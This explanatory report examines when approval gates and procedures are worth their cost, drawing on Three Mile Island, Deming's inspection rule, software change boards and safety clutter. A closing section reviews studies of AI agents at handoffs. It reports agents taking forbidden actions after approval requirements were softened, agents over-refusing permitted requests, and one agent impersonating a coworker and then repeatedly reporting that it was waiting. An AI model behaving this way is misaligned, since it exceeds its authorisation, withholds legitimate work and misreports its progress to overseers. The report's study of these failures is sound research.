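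Even deliberately separating people doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program without consulting one another, then ran each version on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases far more often than independent errors would have. The programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult. Lenders' agents have mostly protected themselves in another way, by adding clauses to loan agreements that oblige lenders to return mistaken payments, which reduces the loss when an error gets through but doesn't make such errors less likely.

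### Three Mile Island and the wrong diagnosis

People can also carefully follow a sound procedure that was meant for a different event. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut down as designed. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

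A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking before the accident, so they were used to high readings. The most misleading instrument measured the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. As water boiled elsewhere in the system, steam pushed more water into this tank, so its level rose while the reactor was losing water.

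The plant's procedure for a loss of coolant described falling pressure and a falling level in the pressuriser. The operators saw falling pressure but a rising level, so the description did not match. Their training had also warned them strongly against letting the pressuriser fill, because they would then lose control of the pressure. When the emergency pumps started automatically, the operators cut the flow. About half of the reactor core melted, although little radiation escaped.

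President Carter's commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, reported in 1979 that the operators' training was inadequate and that the procedures were confusing enough to lead them to the wrong actions. Operators at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, had made the same mistake in 1977, when they cut the emergency flow after a relief valve stuck open. They found the stuck valve in about 20 minutes, and the reactor had been running at low power.

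Emergency procedures at the time were mostly organized by event. Operators had to decide what had gone wrong, then find the procedure for it, so a wrong diagnosis led them to the wrong instructions. After the accident, the American nuclear regulator required plants to rewrite their procedures around symptoms. Operators now start by checking a few conditions that must hold in any emergency, such as the core being covered with water and its heat being carried away. The procedures list the readings and actions for each condition.

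One of these readings is how far the water is below its boiling point at the current pressure. If that margin disappears, operators must keep the emergency pumps running, whether the cause is a stuck valve, a broken pipe or something nobody has thought of. The operators at Three Mile Island could have worked out the margin from their temperature and pressure readings. Under a rule like this, a rising pressuriser level would not have been a reason to cut the flow, and they could have looked for the leak later.

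The case for changing to symptom-based procedures rests mainly on this reasoning, because serious reactor accidents are too rare for a before-and-after comparison. Simulator studies suggest that the change helps operators only up to a point. Emilie Roth and colleagues (1994) watched crews use symptom-based procedures in difficult simulated emergencies and found that the crews still had to work out what was happening, because the procedures did not fully cover every situation.

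Operators may also hesitate to do what the symptoms require. In June 1985 the Davis-Besse nuclear plant lost all water supply to its steam generators. The procedure called for cooling the reactor in a way that would have released radioactive water inside the containment building. The shift supervisor waited because he expected to restore the normal supply within minutes. He was right, but he had treated a blocking gate as an advisory one.

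Symptom-based procedures also depend on accurate instruments. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, after a tsunami knocked out most of the plant's power, a gauge on reactor 1 indicated that water still covered the fuel, although the water level had already fallen below the fuel.

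## When is a gate worth its cost?

A fourth approver at Citibank would have cost another salary and probably caught no more errors. Even an effective check adds work to every job, including the many with no errors. Whether it is worth that work depends on how often errors occur, how many of them it catches and how much damage each would have done.

### Deming's rule

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming worked out that a factory should usually inspect either all the parts it buys or none of them, as he explains in *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*. Suppose inspecting a part costs *c*, and a defective part that gets onto the production line costs *L* to put right. The factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above *c*/*L*, and none if it is below.

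Inspecting a part costs *c*. Leaving it uninspected costs *L* with probability *p*, or *pL* on average. Whichever is cheaper for one part is cheaper for all of them, so inspecting only some is never the best choice. The same calculation applies to office work. If a review costs $20 and a missed error costs $5,000, reviewing every job is cheaper than reviewing none when more than 0.4 per cent of jobs contain an error.

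Deming met a television manufacturer that tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. Only about 1.5 in 10,000 were bad. Replacing a bad one later cost about $30, so the tests would have paid for themselves only if at least one circuit in 100 had been bad. The tests wasted almost $18 on a set with 60 circuits, nearly a tenth of what the set cost to make.

According to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), the rule assumes that the factory considers one kind of part at a time, has good spares to replace bad parts, and tests the finished product before it leaves. It also assumes that a defective part always makes the product fail that test and that a good part never does.

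The process must also be stable, meaning that errors vary at random around a constant rate. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, insisted that someone has to make a factory stable by finding and removing the unusual causes of trouble one at a time, because stability is not its natural state. Once a process is stable, defects fall at random, so inspecting a sample from a batch reveals nothing about the rest of it.

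For quality that swings unpredictably, Deming suggested a rule from Joyce Orsini's 1982 doctoral thesis. The rule is to inspect everything if *L* is at least 1,000 times *c*, and nothing if *L* is less than 10 times *c*. Between those limits, 200 items from each batch are inspected. If all 200 are good, the rest are accepted, and if any are bad, the rest are inspected too. The $20 review would fall in this middle range, since the loss is 250 times the cost.

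Deming wanted factories to improve their processes until they could stop inspecting. Emmanuel Papadakis applied Deming's rule for when to inspect to several manufacturing cases and found that full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. In several of these cases, though, even after a long time the process had not improved enough to stop inspection.

### Errors missed, work delayed and good work stopped

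Deming's rule assumes that inspectors find every defect and delay nothing, which is rarely true of people reviewing one another's work. A fuller version needs more letters. Let *p* be the share of jobs with an error and *d* the share of those errors that the gate catches. *L* is now how much more an escaped error costs than one that someone fixes at the gate. The check costs *c* and waiting for it costs *w*. The gate wrongly stops a share *f* of good jobs, and each wrong stop costs *g*. The gate pays for itself if

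*pdL* > *c* + *w* + (1 − *p*)*fg*

The left side is the average harm the gate prevents per job, and the right side is the gate's average cost per job. The table starts with the $20 review and the $5,000 loss, then adds one complication at a time. All the figures are invented.

| What the calculation includes | Error rate at which the gate breaks even |
|---|---|
| The review costs $20 and catches every error | 0.40% |
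| It catches only 60 per cent of errors | 0.67% |
| It also causes $30 of delay | 1.67% |
| It also stops 5 per cent of good jobs, at $200 each | 1.99% |

With all the complications included, errors must be about five times as common as in the simple version before the review saves more than it costs. A manager who counts only the reviewer's time will therefore approve many gates that lose money.

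An example Deming got from a New York banker shows how much the catch rate matters. Checking a transaction cost 25 cents, correcting an error later cost $500, and staff made at least one error in every 1,000 transactions. That is at least twice the break-even rate of one in 2,000, so Deming recommended checking everything. But he also wrote that checkers in this kind of work may find only half the errors. The break-even rate then doubles to one in 1,000, so if staff make errors at only that rate, the check just covers its cost. Deming's remedy was to have two people do the calculation separately and let a machine compare their answers. This costs more per transaction but misses far fewer errors.

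### Where the arithmetic stops helping

Few organisations know their error rate well enough to compare it with a threshold. Ruling out even a low rate takes a large sample, as with the contaminated bottles. A careful reviewer would need to find no errors in about 450 consecutive jobs to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.67 per cent. Rarer errors are even harder to measure. Deming calculated that if one part in 5,000 is defective, inspecting 80,000 parts would turn up about 16 bad ones. The estimated defect rate would still have a standard error of 25 per cent, and the process might have changed by the time the inspection was finished.

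The calculation also goes wrong when a factory or office adds a gate to existing ones and assumes that it will miss errors independently of the others. Suppose 2 per cent of jobs contain an error, each uncaught error loses $5,000, and the first reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors, leaving them in 0.8 per cent of jobs. A second review that costs $20 per job and catches 60 per cent of the remaining errors prevents $24 of loss per job, so it is just worth having. If the second reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the first and catches only 30 per cent of those remaining, the review prevents $12 of loss per job, which is less than its $20 cost.

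Whether a gate against catastrophic losses is worth its cost can depend entirely on a probability that nobody knows. If a job has one chance in a million of causing a $1 billion loss, the average loss is $1,000 per job, and a $20 review that catches 60 per cent of such errors is well worth its cost. If the chance is one in 100 million, the average loss is $10, and the same review costs more than it saves. No realistic amount of experience will distinguish these two probabilities. The average loss is also a poor guide when a single error could bankrupt the company or kill people. In these cases, it is reasonable to keep a gate that looks too expensive on the best estimate, provided it can catch the error.

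Cost-benefit analysis leaves out some benefits. Deming thought no one could measure the future business a company loses through an unhappy customer. He guessed that if Japanese manufacturers had relied on cost-benefit analysis in 1949, they would have rejected statistical quality control or would still be studying it.

A gate can be worth having for the evidence it produces, even when it prevents no errors. Deming advised manufacturers to keep charts and records to show a court that they had taken due care. This benefit adds an amount *E* to *pdL* on the left side of the inequality, but it is easy to abuse, because almost any form provides evidence of something. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, separate the activities an organisation carries out to manage safety from the prevention of injury. They argue that the activities are primarily a performance, which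 may or may not also prevent injuries. A manager who wants to count *E* should be able to name the person who will ask for the record. If that person needs only a record, the work can usually continue while someone files it.

### What organisation theory adds

The inequality applies to a given task. Organisation theorists have studied for decades which kinds of task suit formal control, and their work helps to guess *d* and *f* before anyone has data.

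The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1967 that the most important features of a task are how many exceptions turn up and whether people have a known method for resolving them. Work is routine if it has few exceptions and known methods, and non-routine if it has many exceptions and no agreed way to resolve them. A gate on routine work can use a test written beforehand. In non-routine work, people often can't say what a good answer looks like until they have studied the problem, so a fixed test will miss real errors and stop good ideas. The Air Force officers who opposed defining a missile too early made this complaint.

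James Thompson's *Organizations in Action*, also from 1967, is more useful for deciding where to put a gate. Thompson looked at how tasks depend on one another. Bank branches mostly share money and a reputation, so common rules are enough to coordinate them. When one group's output is the next group's input, as when fitters return a valve to the operators, the groups need a plan, and a gate fits naturally at the transfer. When work passes back and forth, as between an airline's mechanics and its flight operations, people have to adjust to one another as they go. A separate form for every exchange would slow them down, and a short conversation at a fixed moment, like the pause before surgery, probably works better.

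William Ouchi argued in 1979 that how managers can control work depends on what they know and can measure. If they know which actions lead to a good result, they can control behaviour, and gates between steps are one way to do so. If they can measure the result, they can control output and leave the method to the worker. Managers of a research laboratory may be able to do neither, and Ouchi thought they had to rely on choosing and training people who share the laboratory's values. On this view, a gate in the middle of a job is hard to justify when the finished work is easy to test and redo.

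Two further studies address how to write a procedure once an organisation has decided to have one. Paul Adler and Bryan Borys (1996) distinguished enabling procedures, which help people do the work, from coercive ones, which mainly force them to comply. People using an enabling procedure can fix it when it breaks down, understand the reasons for it, see how their part fits into the whole, and depart from it when the situation requires. Andrew Hale and David Borys reviewed research on safety rules in 2013 and found two views of them. On one view, experts write rules as commands, and any departure is a violation to eliminate. On the other, rules are patterns that skilled people adapt to circumstances, and departures show where the rule doesn't fit. Hale and Borys wanted to combine the two by keeping written rules but making it a central task to monitor and revise them.

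Adaptable rules can be dangerous. The waivers that let Challenger keep flying were also adaptations by skilled people. It seems safer to let workers adapt how they reach a gate than to let them adapt the standard for passing it. Most of this theory comes from argument and case studies, so it is more useful for identifying where a gate might fit badly than for estimating how much one will achieve.

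### Conditions that favour a gate

The arithmetic and the theory together suggest six conditions that count in favour of a gate.

- Errors of a known kind occur at that point. If nobody can name the error, nobody can estimate *p* or write a useful test.
- The next action is hard to reverse. If someone can undo a mistake in a minute, *L* is small.
- The check can detect that particular error. A signature from someone who sees only a summary may leave *d* close to zero.
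- The task is stable enough for last year's test to suit this year's work.
- Whoever runs the gate has the authority to stop the work and sometimes does.
- An outsider needs proof, which gives the gate some value even on jobs with no error.

A gate doesn't need to meet all six conditions. For example, a large enough potential loss can justify a gate even when the task is unstable. But if the check can't detect the error, or nobody has the authority to act on what it finds, the gate prevents nothing, regardless of how well it meets the other conditions. An outsider's need for proof justifies keeping a record, though it justifies holding up the work only if the outsider also requires that.

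### Outside approval of software changes

Software companies offer a good test because they make many changes and can count the failures. At many of them, a change advisory board of managers and specialists from outside the development team must approve each change before customers get it.

DORA, a research programme on software delivery that Google now runs, compared organisations that use such boards with those that don't. Its *Streamlining change approval* reports that outside approval was associated with slower delivery in a 2019 survey. The researchers found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. *Accelerate* (2018), an earlier book by three people involved in the research, had similar results. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the book's finding that outside approval did not correlate with the share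 of changes that fail.

DORA's explanation is that slow approval makes teams save up their changes and release them together. Suppose each change has a 1.6 per cent chance of causing an incident. A release with 20 independent changes then has a 28 per cent chance of causing at least one, and the team has 20 possible causes to examine instead of one. Bundling makes each fault slower to find, even when it doesn't create more of them. If the changes aren't independent, bundling also gives them more opportunity to interfere with one another.

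The survey can't show that boards are useless. It relies on what people report about their own organisations. Organisations with fragile or heavily regulated systems are also probably more likely to set up a board. If a board then brought a high failure rate down to an average one, a survey would find no correlation between boards and failure rates. *Accelerate* called outside approval worse than no approval process at all, which is more than correlations of this kind can support.

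Company records are better evidence than a survey, and Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), collected them from 23 firms. Its report *Implementing technology change* covers more than a million changes made in 2019. About 1.6 per cent of them caused an incident, compared with 3.8 per cent of major changes, which usually had to go to a board. Major changes are more complicated, so the higher rate doesn't show that the boards were ineffective. A better reason to doubt the boards is that they approved over 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and some did not reject any all year.

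A high approval rate is still compatible with a useful board. Teams may prepare more carefully because they know they will face questions, and a board can ask for improvements without rejecting anything. But the rate does limit how much a board can achieve by saying no. Suppose a review costs $500 in staff time and delay and stops one in ten of the changes that would have failed. With the failure rate for major changes, it pays only if an average incident costs more than about $118,000. An automated test that costs $5 and catches half of the failures pays if an incident costs more than about $240. (The costs and catch rates here are invented.)

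Some of the FCA's other findings support the critics. Firms that released smaller changes more often had fewer problems, and emergency changes, which skip some of the usual scrutiny, caused incidents slightly less often than changes in general. The FCA notes that emergency changes often repair systems that have already failed, so staff may not log a new incident when the repair goes wrong. Other findings go against the critics. Firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had fewer incidents, and firms that made more use of DevOps, the fast and automated approach that DORA studies, had a slightly higher failure rate, although the sample was too small to be conclusive. A long-established process may help because people know how to use it. DORA similarly found that teams performed better when they clearly understood how to get a change approved.

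The table applies the six conditions to an outside board and, for contrast, to the permit for cutting into a chemical pipe.

| Condition | Permit to cut into a pipe | Outside board approving an ordinary software change |
|---|---|---|
| Known error at that point | Yes, chemical left in the pipe | Yes, but of many different kinds |
| Hard to reverse | Yes | Often not, if the team can restore the old version |
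| Check can detect it | Yes, if someone tests the isolation | Seldom, from a written description |
| Stable task | Mostly | Varies with the change |
| Authority to stop | Yes, where supervisors enforce it | On paper, though some boards never use it |
| Outsider needs proof | Yes | Yes, in regulated firms |

The board does best in the last row, but DORA points out a simpler way to meet that need. A colleague on the same team reviews the change, and the software platform records who wrote it and who approved it. This satisfies separation of duties, and the colleague understands the code. Automated tests then look for faults. DORA would keep the board for coordinating teams and for decisions that trade speed against business risk. There is still a good case for closer review of a change that permanently alters customers' records, because restoring the old software won't restore the records.

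### Safety clutter

Software teams can count their failures, but serious accidents on a building site are rare enough that an extra form may stay in use for decades without anyone finding out whether it helps. Lingard, in *What is safety clutter, really?*, credits Drew Rae and his colleagues with naming this problem "safety clutter" in 2018. They defined it as procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that don't make the work safer, which this report calls overhead.

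Rae and colleagues described three ways clutter builds up. Organisations duplicate activities, so that a crew records the same hazard on two forms. They also extend a precaution for one dangerous job to every job, and specify activities in more detail than the work needs. Clutter wastes time and makes workers cynical. Cynical workers fill in even the forms that matter carelessly, so a useless gate can lower the catch rate of a useful one.

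The deeper cause is that adding a control is much easier than removing one. *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, an article by myosh, which sells safety software, reports that none of the organisations studied required evidence before adding a safety activity. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) describes the same pattern in newer research on building firms. After a serious accident, firms often imposed a broad requirement that also covered work without the hazard. Other rules had outlived their purpose. A safety coordinator said of one policy, "It is still there, but it does not match what we actually do now."

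This research is persuasive about how clutter accumulates but weaker on how to recognise it. Workers can usually tell when two forms collect the same information, but they can't easily tell whether a precaution prevents a disaster that would happen once in 50 years. Before the bypass at Flixborough failed, anyone who judged design reviews by their results could have called them clutter.

In 2019, the Australian public utility Logan Water and its contractor Downer began a trial examining five paper controls. Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* reports that they recommended abandoning a card on which workers recorded that they had stopped to think, cutting generic material from inductions and meetings before work, and simplifying the written work methods so that reviews covered only important decisions. They kept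 permits to work, to be used with caution, even though these were also strongly associated with clutter. This fits the conditions above, because a permit, unlike a general reminder to think, concerns a particular dangerous job. However, one utility has too few serious accidents for a trial like this to show that dropping the card was safe.

### How to remove a gate safely

Before removing a gate, an organisation needs to find out everything the gate does and who requires it. A software board that never rejects a change may still let the network team know what the payments team plans to release that weekend. If so, the company can drop the approval and keep the announcement. A builder, though, can't drop a form that a client's contract requires. This is one reason *New Findings from SHINe*, from RMIT University in Australia, looks at the demands construction organisations place on one another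 as well as each organisation's own rules.

If a mistake is easy to reverse, the safest first step is to make the gate advisory, so that it no longer stops work. Staff keep doing the check and record what they would have stopped and what then happened to it. After a few months, they know how many real errors the gate was catching and how much good work it was delaying. This experiment is unacceptable where a mistake could kill someone, but staff can keep the gate and plant harmless, known errors in practice jobs to see whether it catches them.

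The next step is to check fewer jobs. Deming warned that factories still need information when they decide not to inspect, and he wanted them to keep looking at some of what arrived. The American military sampling standard MIL-STD-105D had rules for doing this in stages, which Brown and Rutemiller describe. If inspectors accepted ten batches in a row with few enough defects in total, they could move to much smaller samples. If they rejected two batches out of five, they had to apply a stricter test until five in a row passed. If the stricter test was still in force after ten batches, sampling had to stop. Deming disliked the standard because it ignored costs, but an office could borrow the idea of deciding in advance what result will bring a gate back.

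A small sample takes time to reveal a rise in the error rate. Suppose an office handles 1,000 jobs a week, with the $20 review that catches 60 per cent of errors, each of which would cost $5,000. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, the review loses money, so the office cuts it to a random 100 jobs a week and saves a net $4,500 a week. Then a new supplier or a change of software raises the error rate to 2 per cent. Not reviewing the other 900 jobs now loses the office a net $36,000 a week, so each week that nobody notices wipes out eight weeks of savings. The sample used to turn up about one error every three weeks and now turns up slightly more than one a week, and the office could easily take a month to notice the difference.

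It therefore makes sense to start by removing gates whose error rates are far below the break-even point, and gates for errors that customers or machines will soon reveal anyway. Removing a gate close to the break-even point saves little and can cost a lot if conditions change. When the task, staff or equipment changes, there is good reason to bring back full checking for a while, without waiting for the sample to show a problem.

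The office also has to measure errors somewhere other than at the gate. Deming wrote about a company that got rid of eight of its ten inspectors. It recorded fewer defects until the defective goods started coming back with claims.

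## Do AI agents fail at transitions as people do?

A gate is useful only if it targets a known kind of error, and people make many such errors at transitions. AI agents also lose information at transitions, but mostly for different reasons, so a remedy that helps night-shift staff may not help an agent.

Interruptions, hurry and fading memory explain many of the human omissions described earlier. An agent doesn't get tired, and radio calls don't interrupt it halfway through a checklist. But most agents run on a large language model (LLM), which works out each step from the instructions, messages and results available at that moment (its context). Anything missing from the context can't affect the next step, even if it was important earlier in the task.

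Information can be lost when software shortens a long context to make room, or when a summary replaces the original record. An instruction can also change as it passes from one agent to another. A doctor who forgets to mention an allergy may remember it later and phone the ward, but an agent that has only a summary can't recall what the summary left out. However, the original record usually still exists, and the agent can check it if the software allows, which is an advantage over the night crew on Piper Alpha.

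### A restriction that turns into a caveat

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to a restriction when one agent passes work to another. In one task, an agent has to send a summary about a vendor before a deadline. Company policy requires a security review first, and nobody has approved one. The full restriction has four parts: the instruction to stop, the missing approval, the person who can give it, and what the agent may do in the meantime (request approval).

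In each run, a reviewing agent read the full record and identified the missing approval. A model then wrote the handoff. A receiving agent saw the handoff and the goal, but not the policy, and chose an action from a fixed list. Because the reviewer was right in every run and the permissions never changed, any loss happened in the handoff.

In 120 control runs, the handoff left the restriction unaltered. In another 600 runs, 120 for each of five alterations, the handoff presented the restriction differently. In the paper's example, the altered text called the security review a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The receiving agent acknowledged that approval was missing, then asked to send the summary anyway.

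The researchers counted a restriction as deactivated if the handoff turned it into a caveat, postponed it or left out parts of it that the next agent needed. The handoff preserved the restriction in the other runs in the table. A forbidden action is one that the original record ruled out. The last column gives the share of runs in which a separate auditor model found that the handoff had lost information.

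| Handoff | Restriction deactivated (95% interval) | Forbidden action (95% interval) | Loss found by auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the restriction forward (control) | 0% (0–0) | 0% (0–0) | 0% |
| Puts the deadline first | 34.2% (33.3–36.1) | 28.3% (25.0–31.7) | 28.3% |
| Condenses it into an ownership summary | 34.2% (31.3–37.1) | 30.8% (27.8–34.4) | 28.3% |
| Presents a consensus that the risk is low | 35.0% (33.3–37.5) | 25.0% (19.8–30.6) | 30.8% |
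| Leaves the approval to the next agent | 76.7% (70.0–82.3) | 60.8% (56.0–65.7) | 65.0% |
| Cites an earlier, similar case | 38.3% (32.4–44.4) | 24.2% (20.8–27.8) | 27.5% |

Of the 600 altered handoffs, 43.7 per cent deactivated the restriction and about a third led to a forbidden action. The zero rate in the control row is less certain than it looks, because the researchers calculated their intervals by resampling the runs, and resampling can't produce an event that never occurred. Even if the 120 control runs were independent, the true rate could be as high as 2.5 per cent.

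Leaving the approval to the next agent did the most damage. Similarly, each officer on the *Herald of Free Enterprise* could assume that someone else had closed the doors.

A longer chain of summaries damaged the text even more but led to fewer forbidden actions. In 72 runs that compressed the record over several simulated steps, 97.2 per cent of handoffs deactivated the restriction (interval 93.3 to 100) and 31.9 per cent led to a forbidden action (25.0 to 37.5). When the compression kept a fixed set of fields, 27.8 per cent deactivated the restriction and no agent chose a forbidden action.

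### How much depends on the model and the task

The main experiment used six model configurations: DeepSeek V4-Pro with and without extended reasoning, two sizes of Qwen3.5, MiniMax-M2.7 and GPT-5.4-mini. Their results differed widely. The paper's percentages imply that 960 altered handoffs, including those in longer chains, led to 272 forbidden actions, of which the two DeepSeek configurations took 219. The other four chose a forbidden action after 8.3 per cent of altered handoffs, and GPT-5.4-mini never did. Sun and colleagues tested whether the result depended on one model by leaving out one configuration at a time, but every test still included at least one DeepSeek configuration.

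A smaller test of seven more configurations also gave mixed results. GPT-5.4 chose a forbidden action in 17.6 per cent of runs with extended reasoning and in none without it. DeepSeek V4-Flash without extended reasoning chose one in 50 per cent of runs.

The tasks only loosely resemble office work. The companies and documents are invented, the permissions never change, and the agent picks a labelled action instead of using real software. The researchers also told the receiving agent to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let caveats stop it, so some of the forbidden actions resulted from those instructions. A deployed agent that could look up the policy might do better.

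The researchers also chose the alterations, so the table doesn't measure how often agents write such handoffs unprompted. A separate comparison had more worrying results on this point. A light summary deactivated the restriction in 12 of 48 runs and led to no forbidden actions. An ordinary handoff that went through two simulated summaries deactivated it in all 48, and 26 of those runs ended in a forbidden action.

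### Putting the restriction back

Sun and colleagues tested repairs on 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, giving each to two receiving set-ups. Without repairs, 85.2 per cent of runs ended in a forbidden action. Restoring all four parts of the restriction reduced that share to zero, and raised the share of runs in which the receiving agents recognised the restriction from 6.2 to 99.2 per cent.

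A related test added back one part at a time, with 64 runs for each. The rate of forbidden actions started at 81.2 per cent. Adding the missing condition lowered it only to 73.4 per cent. Naming the person with authority lowered it to 21.9 per cent, stating what the agent could do instead lowered it to 10.9 per cent, and adding the instruction to stop lowered it to zero. Adding a part also meant updating status fields and sometimes the recommended action, so these figures don't measure the effect of the wording alone.

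An agent can also avoid the forbidden action even though the handoff is still damaged. When the researchers told receiving agents to check for authorisation, the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2 to 1.6 per cent. But the handoff text had not improved, so any later agent that relied on it would have the same problem.

### Failures in teams of agents

Handoffs cause fewer of the failures in teams of agents than this experiment might suggest. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified failures in 1,642 recorded runs into 14 kinds. About 32 per cent were failures of coordination between agents and 23.5 per cent were failures to check the work properly. The other 44.2 per cent came under the design of the system, a group that includes disobeying the task and repeating steps. (Other papers often quote different shares. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent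 Systems* (2026), for example, gives 36.94 per cent for coordination and 21.30 per cent for verification.)

Loss of context accounted for just 2.8 per cent of failures. The coordination group also covers more than handoffs, including agents whose actions don't match their own reasoning. Cemri and colleagues used models that are now old. Their two redesigns raised success rates by 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points, so better design can prevent some of these failures.

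These shares have a similar weakness to the percentages of air accidents near the ground. They leave out the handoffs that went well, so they can't show that a handoff is riskier than any other step. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a newer classification, also covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for where the failure began in each of 95 failed runs, some of them from Cemri and colleagues' collection. Only eight began with a fault in coordination. Forty began with a wrong decision that the agent had enough information to avoid, and 25 with an invented fact or result. The initial error then often spread when one agent sent it to another, which acted on it.

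When a failure did begin at a handoff, it could mislead every later agent. In 10 of 59 runs of one system, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted description of the task, so the agents answering never saw the real question. A checking agent could then approve a good answer to the wrong question.

Unlike the night crew on Piper Alpha, who could not see the missing valve from the control room, the agents usually had the information they needed. In 68 of the 95 failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 60 of those no agent acted on evidence it had received. In 19 of the 60, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on, as the receiving agent did with the vendor summary. Wang and colleagues used Claude, a language model, for this classification and did not have human annotators repeat it. Where humans had already labelled the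 decisive mistake, Claude placed the start of the failure within one step of it 59 per cent of the time.

Some failures have no human equivalent. In 25 of 58 runs by another system, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The people who labelled these 25 runs blamed a different agent in 21 of them.

Adding another agent can also add failures. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied the same 14 failure categories to agents that could consult a stronger model. On software repair tasks, poor checking remained common, and some forms of consultation introduced many cases of agents ignoring what another agent told them. Such failures were less prominent on customer-service tasks.

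The simplest remedy may be to have fewer handoffs. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research in which single agents with the same tools and information often matched or beat teams at much lower cost. Hospitals can't avoid handoffs because doctors have to sleep, but a company can often give a job to one agent instead of splitting it among five.

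### Following a written procedure

Agents also make mistakes when they are given the whole procedure. *SOP-Bench* (2025) gives agents tasks based on procedures that human experts wrote for industries such as healthcare and finance, with simulated tools and known correct answers. Claude 4 Opus had the best average score, 73.8 per cent. Even the best combination of model and method ranged from 100 per cent on patient intake to 57 per cent on a procedure called Know Your Business.

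Newer models don't always do better. In *One Step at a Time* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 63.3 per cent and the older Claude 4 Opus scored 72.4. Age isn't the only difference between them, since Anthropic sells Sonnet as a cheaper line than Opus. Both models date from 2025, so these scores may understate what current models can do.

A separate benchmark with almost the same name, SOPBench, covers seven kinds of customer service, including banks and libraries. Its procedures permit some requests and forbid others. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) reports that agents with the procedure in their instructions blocked 94 per cent of forbidden requests but completed only 64 per cent of permitted ones. When a second language model judged each action, 98 per cent of forbidden requests were blocked, but only 24 per cent of permitted ones were completed. When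 software enforced the procedure's conditions directly, agents completed 90 per cent of permitted requests.

These agents mostly erred by refusing permitted work, whereas agents with altered handoffs went ahead with forbidden work. An organisation that counted only forbidden actions would therefore consider the second language model an excellent control, even though about three-quarters of permitted requests failed.

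An agent can also skip a step and still get the correct result, so checking only the result can miss the error. *MANTRA* (2026) provides 285 benchmarks in six fields that automatically check an agent's whole sequence of actions.

### Handovers between people and AI

When a person hands work to a successor, AI can help by combining the person's account with the system's log. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026), 13 students played a game in which they fetched medicines and carried messages for five patients. They had ten minutes, interrupted halfway through by a memory puzzle, and then five minutes to write a report for whoever took over. The log recorded where they went and what they picked up, but not what the characters told them.

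The researchers estimated how much searching each report would save a successor and how much harm its errors would do, both in the same invented unit. The students' own reports saved a median of 159 units, and their errors did 136 units of harm. Most of the errors were misremembered names, places and tasks. The researchers then built a system that extracted facts from the report and the log, compared them and flagged conflicts before a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, wrote a new report. The new reports saved 549 units, and their errors did 46 units of harm. Reports written from the log alone had a median harm of zero but saved less searching, because the log didn't include the conversations.

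Given both sources and a single prompt, the same small model saved about as much searching, but its errors lost 180 units. At the handover, it repeated the students' memory errors and, unlike them, also added facts that were in neither source.

That problem largely disappeared with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which did at least as well with a single prompt as with the structured system. The extra structure may therefore be worth less as models improve, but it still lets someone see where each fact came from if the system records it.

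The study is small, and nobody took over the game, so the savings are estimates. The researchers also deliberately kept the conversations out of the log, which favours combining the two sources. Advice, such as to focus on one patient at a time, made up an average of 35 per cent of the clauses in each student's report, but the scoring gave no credit for it.

### Which human remedies carry over

| Remedy | Does it suit agents? | Basis |
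|---|---|---|
| Write down the current state and what it forbids | Yes | Tested in simulated tasks |
| Name who can lift a restriction | Probably | Tested in simulated tasks, with mixed results |
| Have the receiver repeat the main points | Perhaps, if they include what the receiver may not do | Analogy with I-PASS |
| Let the receiver refuse the work | Probably | Analogy with the hand-back of equipment |
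| Limit hours and prevent interruptions | No | Relies on a human weakness |

Naming an owner had a large effect when it was the only repair, but omitting the owner from an otherwise complete repair did not change the agents' choices. The measurement is also doubtful, because a panel of model judges agreed with the automatic scoring on ownership only 65 per cent of the time. A human owner can also face consequences, which is a good reason to name a person on the handoff.

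None of these experiments tested read-back between agents. In the vendor example, the receiving agent would probably have passed an ordinary read-back, because it acknowledged the missing approval. A better read-back would require the agent to state which action it must not take until someone approves it.

The reply also has to come from the right party. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that needed to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some software. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for an answer. A rule requiring confirmation of receipt within a few turns would very likely have exposed the mistake.

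*Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 115 chip-design systems, treats a handoff as accepted only when the work meets the receiver's requirements. An agent may successfully finish a circuit file that the next tool has to reject because the timing constraints are out of date. The plant technician who inspects a valve before taking it back applies the same principle. The definition is sensible, but the survey doesn't test whether acceptance checks reduce errors.

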